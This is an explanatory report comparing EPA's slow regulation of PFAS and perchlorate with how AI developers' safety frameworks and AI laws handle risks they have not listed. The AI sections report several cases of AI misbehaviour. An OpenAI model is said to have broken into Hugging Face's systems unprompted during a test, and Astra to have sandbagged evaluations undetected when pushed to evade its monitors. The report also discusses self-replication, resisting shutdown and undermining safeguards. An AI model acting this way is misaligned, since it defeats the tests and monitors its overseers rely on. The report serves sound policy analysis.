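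The ruling also complicates EPA's proposal to rescind its 2024 decisions to regulate the PFAS chemicals PFHxS, PFNA and GenX and the mixtures, because the court seems to have forbidden EPA from withdrawing a decision to regulate. The act also requires any revised limit to protect health at least as well as the old one. EPA argues that it broke the comment procedures in 2024, which may let it avoid both obstacles, because decisions that were invalid from the start would not need withdrawing.

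### The record since 1996

PEER's *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026) goes through EPA's determinations round by round. It leaves out those of April 2024, which EPA made in the same document as the PFAS limits. Adding them gives this record:

| Final determinations | To regulate | Not to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | none | 9 |
| 2008 | none | 11 |
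| 2011 | perchlorate | none |
| 2016 | none | 4 |
| 2021 | PFOA, PFOS | 6 |
| 2024 | PFHxS, PFNA, GenX, and mixtures of these with PFBS | none |
| 2026 | none | 9 |

EPA has decided on 45 individual contaminants in 30 years and chose to regulate six of them, or 13 percent. It now wants to undo three of those six decisions and would prefer not to have made a fourth. The three chemicals it decided to regulate in 2024 were on the candidate list only as members of the PFAS group, not under their own names. Excluding them, EPA has decided on 42 contaminants and chosen to regulate three.

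PEER counted 209 listed chemicals and groups, about a fifth of which have had a final determination. Three chemicals have been on all six lists. Strontium, which utilities found everywhere they tested for it, was up for a decision in 2016, but EPA postponed the decision and has not set a new date.

Missing data is the usual reason that EPA doesn't reach a decision. *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026) describes how EPA worked through the 81 entries on the fifth list. Only 35 passed a first check for enough health and occurrence data. The other 46 dropped out before EPA had to consider whether they were dangerous enough to regulate. After a closer look at the 35, 14 remained, and EPA decided on nine of those.

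### The European directive of 2026

The European Commission proposed new standards for water pollutants in October 2022, and Directive 2026/805 took effect about three and a half years later, in May 2026. Governments have until 2039, about 17 years after the proposal, to meet the new standards for surface water, and EU water law allows extensions in some circumstances.

The final stage is long partly because a government cleaning up a river must find the sources, change permits and wait for pollution to wash out of the sediment, whereas a water utility can install a filter. The EU's limits for PFAS in tap water took less time. Legislators adopted them in December 2020, and they have been binding since January 2026, more than three years before the American ones.

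### Why it takes so long

Secrecy accounts for more of the PFOA delay than anything else. If DuPont had published its findings in 1961, other toxicologists could have followed them up. Since 1976 American law has required companies to tell EPA promptly about evidence of substantial risk, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's claims that it had failed to do so. But secrecy probably explains little of the 29 years after May 2000, and it played no obvious part in the perchlorate case.

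The lack of a test method explains a few more years of the delay for PFAS. EPA had no validated method for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water until about 2009. It chose the contaminants for its second round of monitoring in 2007, so it could not include these two until the third round, which produced results between 2013 and 2015. Because the rounds run on a five-year cycle, a method that is ready slightly too late can delay the data by five years. Perchlorate had a method by 1999, and monitoring began soon afterward.

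To regulate a contaminant, EPA must find that it "may" harm health, which is a low standard of proof. EPA must also make two harder findings, that the contaminant occurs widely enough at high enough levels and that a national rule would make a meaningful difference. This test is sensible for most chemicals, but it works badly when toxicologists disagree about the safe level, because the number of affected systems depends on that level. For perchlorate, estimates of the share of systems affected ranged from 4 percent to 0.002 percent.

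Cost-benefit analysis is also often blamed for the delays. The law requires EPA to compare the costs and benefits of every proposed limit, and for perchlorate the costs are higher. For a limit of 20 micrograms per liter, EPA estimates annual costs of $16.1 million and benefits of $8.3 million if it discounts the future at 3 percent a year. At 7 percent, the costs are $18.9 million and the benefits only $1.6 million. The benefits fall so much at the higher rate because they consist largely of the extra money that children with higher IQs will earn as adults. A dollar 30 years from now is worth 41 cents today at 3 percent and 13 cents at 7 percent.

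About half the cost is testing and paperwork, because about 66,000 water systems would have to test for a chemical that very few of them have. A looser limit would hardly help, because they would all still have to test. But the costs average less than $250 per system per year, and EPA acknowledges that its figures leave out several possible benefits, including fewer cases of heart disease.

Yet the cost-benefit analysis did not cause the perchlorate delay. EPA was already years past its deadline when it published its first comparison of costs and benefits in 2019. The law also lets EPA go ahead when costs exceed benefits, as it is doing now. EPA had to do the same analysis for the PFAS limits, a far more expensive rule at an estimated cost of around $1.5 billion a year, and still finished on schedule.

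So far, litigation has sped up the process more than it has slowed it. A perchlorate limit is on its way only because NRDC sued. Much of the human evidence on PFOA also comes from a lawsuit. A 2004 settlement between DuPont and residents near its West Virginia plant paid for a health study of about 69,000 people, and the scientists in charge concluded in 2011 and 2012 that PFOA was probably linked to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The industry's challenge to the 2024 limits has not changed the compliance date, but it may have made some utilities slower to start building, since they don't want to pay for filters that the law may not require.

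Politics clearly matters to the PFAS limits now. Willson (2026) reports in *Dems ask EPA to reconsider 'forever chemicals' rollback* that 26 Senate Democrats asked EPA in August 2026 to drop the rescission. Politics can also affect what people know about PFAS. In PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026), two former EPA officials who worked on a study of which industries discharge PFAS say the administration has held it up.

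But the party in power doesn't predict these decisions very well. The first Trump administration signed the decision to regulate PFOA and PFOS in its last days, and the second is keeping both limits. The Biden administration reviewed the withdrawal of the decision to regulate perchlorate and concluded in March 2022 that the science supported the withdrawal, according to EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*. Views also differ within a single administration. Two months after EPA issued its court-ordered perchlorate proposal, another part of the government published *Advocacy Calls on EPA to Withdraw Proposed Perchlorate Standards* (2026) on behalf of small businesses and small water systems.

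None of these explanations covers both cases. PFOA and PFOS were a company secret for decades, and EPA then moved them slowly through stages that had no deadline. Perchlorate was never a secret, and EPA missed its deadline for it because the agency had committed to setting a limit before deciding how to calculate one. In both cases, delay was easiest when nobody outside EPA could force a decision. NRDC could sue over perchlorate only because EPA had a deadline.

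### The case for waiting

Congress tried to speed up regulation with the 1986 law, which required EPA to regulate an initial 83 contaminants within three years and set a quota of 25 more every three years. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* that the schedule "proved unworkable". A Senate committee complained in 1995 that EPA's experts had "to spend scarce resources searching for dangers that often do not exist", and Congress abolished the quota the following year.

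The nine determinations of March 2026 support the committee's point. For four of the nine substances, no water system had a result above the health-based level. Microcystins, which are toxins from algae, exceeded their level in the largest share of systems, 0.2 percent. Permethrin, an insecticide, has a health-based level of 3,000 micrograms per liter, and laboratories could have detected as little as 0.04. A limit for permethrin would have made tens of thousands of utilities test, at their customers' expense, for a substance that isn't in their water.

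Perchlorate may be an even better example. If EPA had set a limit near 4 micrograms per liter by its 2014 deadline, some towns would have built treatment plants to remove perchlorate at concentrations that EPA now considers safe.

This defense has two weaknesses. First, EPA chooses which contaminants to decide on and needs good data before it can decide, so its 39 negative decisions are weak evidence about the listed substances it has never decided on. Second, the evidence is not always reassuring. EPA first set an advisory level for PFOA in 2009, at 400 nanograms per liter. It lowered the level to 70 in 2016, for PFOA and PFOS combined, and to an interim 0.004 in 2022, far below what any laboratory could measure. The binding limit is 4. While EPA was lowering these levels, people kept drinking PFOA, which stays in the body for years.

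Waiting is easier to defend when a contaminant leaves the body quickly and is rare in tap water. It is also easier to defend when someone uses the time to learn more, as EPA did for perchlorate between 2013 and 2018. For PFOA, the years between the end of monitoring in 2015 and the decision in 2021 are harder to justify, because EPA knew by 2016 that concentrations in some water systems, serving millions of people, had exceeded its own advisory level.

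### What protected people in the meantime

An interim measure is a protective duty that applies while regulators gather evidence for a permanent limit. The United States has few at the national level. EPA's main tool is the health advisory, which gives a concentration the agency considers safe, along with advice on testing and treatment. EPA published one for perchlorate in December 2008, at 15 micrograms per liter, to help state and local officials while it decided whether to set a binding limit. Advisories are not legally binding, so they are not interim measures in the full sense, but many utilities act on them, partly because customers can look up the number.

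The Safe Drinking Water Act lets states set their own binding limits. Massachusetts set one for perchlorate in 2006 and California did in 2007, both before EPA published its advisory. People there will have had a limit for more than 20 years by the time a national one applies. In 2020, New Jersey and New York set limits of 10 to 14 nanograms per liter for PFOA and PFOS, which were looser than the national limits but came nine years earlier.

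State limits may also have weakened the case for a national one. When EPA contacted the water systems with the most perchlorate, it found that many had already reduced it. The share of systems above the level of concern fell from 0.8 percent in the 2008 analysis to 0.03 percent or less in the 2020 analysis, though the level itself barely changed (from 15 to 18 micrograms per liter). Better data and treatment probably each explain part of the drop. EPA then cited the low figure as a reason not to regulate. That is reasonable if the remaining systems can reduce perchlorate on their own, but it leaves their customers with no right to cleaner water.

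For most Americans, exposure to PFOA and PFOS fell most because manufacturers stopped making them. 3M phased out PFOS after 2000, and eight companies agreed with EPA in 2006 to phase out PFOA by 2015. Between 1999 and 2018, average blood levels in Americans fell by more than 85 percent for PFOS and about 70 percent for PFOA, although neither had a binding national limit in drinking water. However, the agreements did not stop companies from switching to GenX, and they did little for towns whose groundwater was already contaminated.

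Some of those towns got help through the courts. DuPont's 2004 settlement paid for filters at six water districts, and in 2023 several manufacturers agreed to pay American water systems more than $11 billion. EPA has designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances so that it can make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. A federal court upheld that designation in August 2026. However, Westerling notes in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's Hazardous Substance Designation For PFOA, PFOS* that utilities still worry they could be liable themselves.

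Guidelines are easier to withdraw than binding limits. In September 2026 EPA withdrew guidelines intended to keep PFAS out of drinking water. Weston (2026), in *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water*, called the withdrawal a heavy blow to North Carolina, where about 3.5 million people drink contaminated water. EPA has also spent more than a year trying to repeal the binding limit on GenX, but has not yet succeeded.

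## The capabilities that AI companies keep on watch

Congress wrote the criteria EPA uses to decide whether to regulate a contaminant, but AI companies write their own criteria for deciding which capabilities get a threshold. Few are as explicit as those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It sorts dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, where a model that reaches a threshold must have safeguards, and Research Categories, which have no thresholds of their own. OpenAI studies the capabilities in the Research Categories and may act on what it learns, so they are on watch in the sense used earlier.

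### OpenAI's criteria for setting a threshold

The framework deals only with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To become a Tracked Category, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can describe a chain of causes that leads from the model to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
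- Severe: at least one realistic scenario would cause harm on the scale just described.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to undo it.

The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the model itself).

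A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas when it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold when it creates a new kind of danger. For self-improvement, a High model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Under one definition, a Critical model produces a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

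| Status | What OpenAI commits to do |
|---|---|
| Research Category | Study how the harm could happen, develop tests, publish summaries where feasible |
| Tracked Category, below High | Test each new model that might plausibly reach a threshold before releasing it |
| Tracked Category, High | Have safeguards in place before release, and security controls during development |
| Tracked Category, Critical | Also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model |

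The last of the five criteria excludes any harm that builds up gradually and is reversible in principle, however many people it affects. The emotional reliance on ChatGPT that OpenAI found in users' conversations is probably such a harm, and OpenAI handles it outside the framework.

### What happens when there is no good test

OpenAI named five Research Categories in 2025:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing them.
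- Sandbagging is performing differently in tests than in real use, usually worse, so that the tests are misleading.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep going.
- Undermining safeguards covers deception and sabotage, such as hiding weaknesses in the code of a safety system.
- Nuclear and radiological capability is the ability to help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat.

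OpenAI says these areas either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, or are dangerous mainly because they could weaken the safeguards against other risks. It promises to review each one "periodically". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework, then considers whether to recommend a change. No test result automatically leads to promotion, and the decision has no deadline.

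OpenAI keeps the nuclear category on watch because it can't build a good test on its own, so the capability fails the "measurable" criterion. It points out that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret, so the danger "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". OpenAI does not doubt that such a weapon could cause severe harm, but it notes that would-be builders face large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, which make that harm less likely.

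OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and it tests whether they do. Those tests measure how often a model declines to help, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

Requiring a test is practical, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But the requirement leaves the weakest protection against the hazards people understand least. OpenAI gets around this problem for Tracked Categories by treating a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. It can't do the same for Research Categories, because those have no thresholds.

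A Research Category can still have practical effects through its connection to the Tracked Categories. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, for instance, the framework's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on how OpenAI would prevent harm by a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. If testers find that the same model can undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for the safeguards must account for this. The framework lists these as "potential" responses, but they are more than the US Contaminant Candidate List requires of anyone outside EPA.

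### Which capabilities have moved

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. The 2025 revision rearranged the list.

| Capability | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Tracked |
| Long-range autonomy | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Research |
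| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Research |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |
| Sandbagging | No separate category | Research |
| Undermining safeguards | No separate category | Research |

OpenAI moved no capability up. It removed the thresholds for three capabilities and put them on watch, and it dropped persuasion from the framework. It said it moved the two kinds of autonomy because its account of how they would lead to harm was not yet mature enough. It said it dropped persuasion because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and many of them needed societal solutions. OpenAI still forbids the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations.

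Persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law. The framework covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower bar than thousands of deaths. It names "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It describes tiers of increasing ability for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". Within three years, the capability had a threshold, was dropped from the list and was added back as one to watch.

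The same document comes close to promoting several Research Categories. Its loss-of-control tiers describe models that work alone for long periods, evade monitoring or acquire resources despite resistance. But apart from the parts about self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too and does not attach specific safeguards to each.

There is no sign that OpenAI has formally promoted any capability on watch to a Tracked Category. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models it released that November, assesses the same three Tracked Categories as in April 2025. In those 19 months, the evidence on some of the capabilities on watch grew considerably. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. No person had directed the attack, which makes it close to the framework's description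 of long-range autonomy, yet that category is apparently still on watch.

### Google's lower thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also uses the word "tracked", but in a different sense. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which a model reaches earlier and which concern significant but not severe harm.

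Google has defined these lower levels in two areas where it already had critical ones. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is AI research and misalignment, where the new level concerns a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. A model that reaches a lower level goes through a proportionate version of the process for critical levels. Google has to assess the remaining risk and judge it acceptable before release. For a model at a critical level, Google also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

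So a Tracked Capability Level is a threshold, and a capability that has one is not on watch. The level is like a second, lower limit for a contaminant that already had one. It is useful because the company has to start paying attention sooner, but it does not cover dangers outside the areas Google has named.

Harmful manipulation is closer to a watchlist entry. Google defines a critical level for it but labels that level exploratory and has not added a lower one. Manipulation therefore has a higher formal status at Google than at OpenAI, though neither company appears confident that it can measure this capability.

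Google says that it continues to assess whether severe risks might arise in other areas and will update its approach "as appropriate", but it publishes no list of candidates and sets no date for a decision. Under its framework, Google deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the defined levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause significant harm. This reasoning holds only if Google has already named all the abilities that could cause such harm. Google's other safety practices might catch something the framework misses.

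The framework also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn Google that a model may be nearing a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, one permitted response is to change the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by making the next one less likely.

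### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic once kept something very like a watchlist. From October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy included a list of capabilities under investigation. The company thought these capabilities might need stronger safeguards but could not yet define a threshold for them. The only entry was cyber operations.

Anthropic's policy was otherwise built on fixed safety levels, each with safeguards that a model would need once it reached a certain capability threshold. Anthropic found it hard to tell when a model had reached one. In May 2025 it applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

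Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, replaced much of this system with regular risk reports, in which Anthropic sets out its evidence and argues that the overall risk is acceptable. One of its reasons was that its models had come to pass most short tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer use these tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It also thought that the strongest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for any company to implement alone.

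In principle, an argument about overall risk can cover a capability that nobody has listed, which a fixed set of thresholds cannot. But people writing a safety argument can overlook the same things as people writing a list. Outsiders also have a harder time saying that a company has failed to make its case than that its model has crossed a threshold.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that fails to write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) in a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. OpenAI tries to reduce this uncertainty by running models at their highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and in versions that hardly ever refuse. Even so, it regards the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model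 may do in real use.

Chance alone can hide an ability. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Then over *n* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time and evaluators try 20 times, they have an 18 percent chance of seeing a success and will otherwise record a score of zero. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once, and can usually tell which attempt worked, because a working exploit gets into the target. For the evaluators, 20 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

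More attempts would solve that problem, but they would not show what the model could do with a tool nobody has built yet. When an approved laboratory reports no PFOA in a water sample, the concentration is very probably below 4 nanograms per liter. An AI evaluator who records a failure has no comparable upper limit on how much capability the test could have missed.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that when the company pushed its Astra model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being pushed. OpenAI's framework calls for addressing sandbagging with either a way of testing that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate based on the model's honest results. Both would be hard to do if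 nobody can tell which results are honest. Sandbagging is an awkward capability to leave on watch because every threshold in the framework relies on tests that it could spoil.

The framework is not entirely consistent in treating test scores as lower bounds on a model's capability. If a model scores below certain levels on OpenAI's automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it does not have High or Critical capability, which treats the low score as an upper bound. OpenAI can ask human experts to investigate further, and it says that it includes safety margins, which make the conclusion safer but not certain.

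### How Astra reached a threshold with no safeguards specified

The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for the Critical threshold. In all three Tracked Categories, it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified them. It also said that OpenAI had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026, the company found that a new model, Astra, might already have reached that threshold.

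| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
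| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find "zero-days" of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company could no longer rule out this level of capability after a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments.

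OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. In tests led by human experts, Astra took control of a computer through a well-defended browser once the browser had opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

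These results are impressive but do not quite match the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI had to judge that a model able to do this to a browser and an operating system could do the same to other systems. The company probably erred on the side of caution, and waiting for a more complete demonstration would have been hard to justify.

OpenAI then had to work out the missing safeguards for a model it had already built. It considered two dangers, that criminals would misuse Astra and that Astra would itself do something unauthorized. To reduce misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests where people try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, an attacker with an 8.5 percent chance of success on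 each try would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. OpenAI therefore also runs separate programs that look for misuse and applies stricter rules to accounts that seem risky. At first, it also allowed only a small group of testers to use the most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its models for unauthorized action. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces (roughly, each word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI pages staff about any likely breach of an important security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation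 needed for the activity it covers.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, was not involved, so the most serious incident so far came from a model that OpenAI had not placed at the top threshold.

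OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behavior. It gave the model the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but the result is open to the same doubts as any other, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

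Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on how one reads it. OpenAI paused some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, which is not a full halt. In its defense, until September 1 it had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, and by then it had described safeguards that it judged sufficient. But the framework calls for safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI has described what it did for one model without publishing a standard that others could use to check the next. It also did not deliver the promised update before the model.

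By early December, OpenAI did not seem to have replaced the 2025 framework, even though one of its models had been at the Critical level for three months. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an aspiration. The company said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

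It is also unclear how many people are working on it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### How well the frameworks deal with unknown risks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks that existed by then against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks. A company that adopted all the best practices from the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 percent.

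SaferAI scored documents, so companies get no credit for good work they don't describe. The scores also depend on the criteria SaferAI chose. But the weakness it found in the handling of unknown risks is easy to see in OpenAI's texts. A summary of OpenAI (2023), the first version of the Preparedness Framework, lists a process for identifying unknown risks among its main elements. The 2025 version has no section on this. It describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on outside experts and governments. It does not specify when the assessment takes place or what would put a new capability on the list.

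### The companies' case for flexibility

The companies argue that they need room to change their minds. Google writes that it can't always anticipate which precautions will suit models more capable than today's, so it may choose them when a model reaches a given level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document". The company now releases models more often, and some improvements come from better reasoning rather than more training, which makes them harder to plan for. A detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have been wrong by 2026.

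A short list also has advantages. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for inclusion so that the most severe risks get the attention they deserve, and a company that tracked fifty capabilities might test all of them badly. Some dangers may not suit testing before release. OpenAI thinks the best way to handle influence operations is to watch for them once a model is in use, because the harm depends on how people use the model at scale.

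The Astra case somewhat supports this. OpenAI adopted token-by-token monitoring largely because of an unforeseen incident, and a list of Critical safeguards written in 2025 might have left such monitoring out. The company also accepted delays and extra costs that test results did not strictly require.

But the same flexibility allows a company to loosen its rules. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google's framework likewise counts the availability of similar, less protected models as a reason to consider a release acceptable. Each company judges for itself whether these conditions hold, just after a competitor has released a model and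 while its own awaits release.

An organization can also set a date for writing a rule before it knows what the rule will say. In April 2025, OpenAI could not have known exactly what a Critical cyber model would need, but it knew that it would have to decide. It set no date for doing so, much as EPA has no deadline for deciding on any particular contaminant. OpenAI ended up needing the decision on the night of August 6, 2026, when its staff concluded that they could no longer rule out the danger.

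## What AI law requires for risks it does not name

The largest AI developers now have to satisfy laws as well as their own safety frameworks, and each law has its own list of dangers. If the list is closed, the law imposes no duties for dangers missing from it, but an open list also requires developers to look for dangers that lawmakers did not think of. American states have so far written closed lists, while the European Union's is partly open.

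### The EU's duty to look for other risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread through the many products that use a model. The act presumes that a model falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

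A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Independent experts led the nine months of drafting on its part about systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It specifies four risks that developers must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes such attacks or accidents easier to cause, or worse.
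- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also list other "risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". They have to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include public mental health, economic security, the concentration of power, and animal welfare.

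When compiling the list, a developer must consider three kinds of information. The first is general evidence, which might come from research papers, incident databases, forecasts, or interviews with experts and members of the public. The second is what the developer knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is relevant information from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these rules), the office's scientific panel, and other bodies the office endorses for this purpose.

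The last of these gives the AI Office something close to a watchlist. If the office published a warning about a new capability, every developer following the Code would have to consider it, and nobody would need to amend the Code first. But the office has no duty to publish such warnings, and developers would still decide for themselves whether the risk was systemic.

To help with that decision, the chapter lists features that make a risk more serious, such as how quickly it could materialize and how hard it would be to reverse. It also lists 14 kinds of capability that could create risk. They include several that OpenAI keeps on watch, such as operating autonomously, self-replicating and evading human oversight.

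Once a developer identifies a risk as systemic, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also run open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours" and define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit the risk, the developer can use other criteria, except for the four specified risks. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A developer can therefore set a threshold for a capability that was on no list, without any action by a legislature.

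A weakness of these rules is that developers judge for themselves which risks count as systemic. For example, a developer would have to consider emotional reliance on chatbots as a risk to public mental health. It could then drop this risk from the list because people also become attached to much weaker chatbots, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. That would be a fair reading of the definition. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules, and wanted the Commission to enforce them only for risks specific to the frontier.

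METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the Code, contains a commitment to publish the reasons for including or excluding each risk, which would at least let outsiders dispute the choice.

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for these models through the AI Office. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission could easily show that a developer had ignored one of the four specified risks, but if the developer missed a risk that nobody had named, the Commission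 would have to argue that a better search would have found it.

The Commission would also need people who could find such a risk themselves. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended a technical foresight unit and an AI safety staff of 100. They also wanted the Commission to review the Code regularly, for instance every two years, and to be able to make emergency updates in exceptional cases.

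### One closed list in three states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a template, and they list the same dangers.

All three laws are built around the term "catastrophic risk". In SB 53, the text of which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, this means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident that involves a model "doing any of the following":

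- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list has no catch-all, and no agency can add a fourth item. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. Amendments merged that definition into "catastrophic risk".

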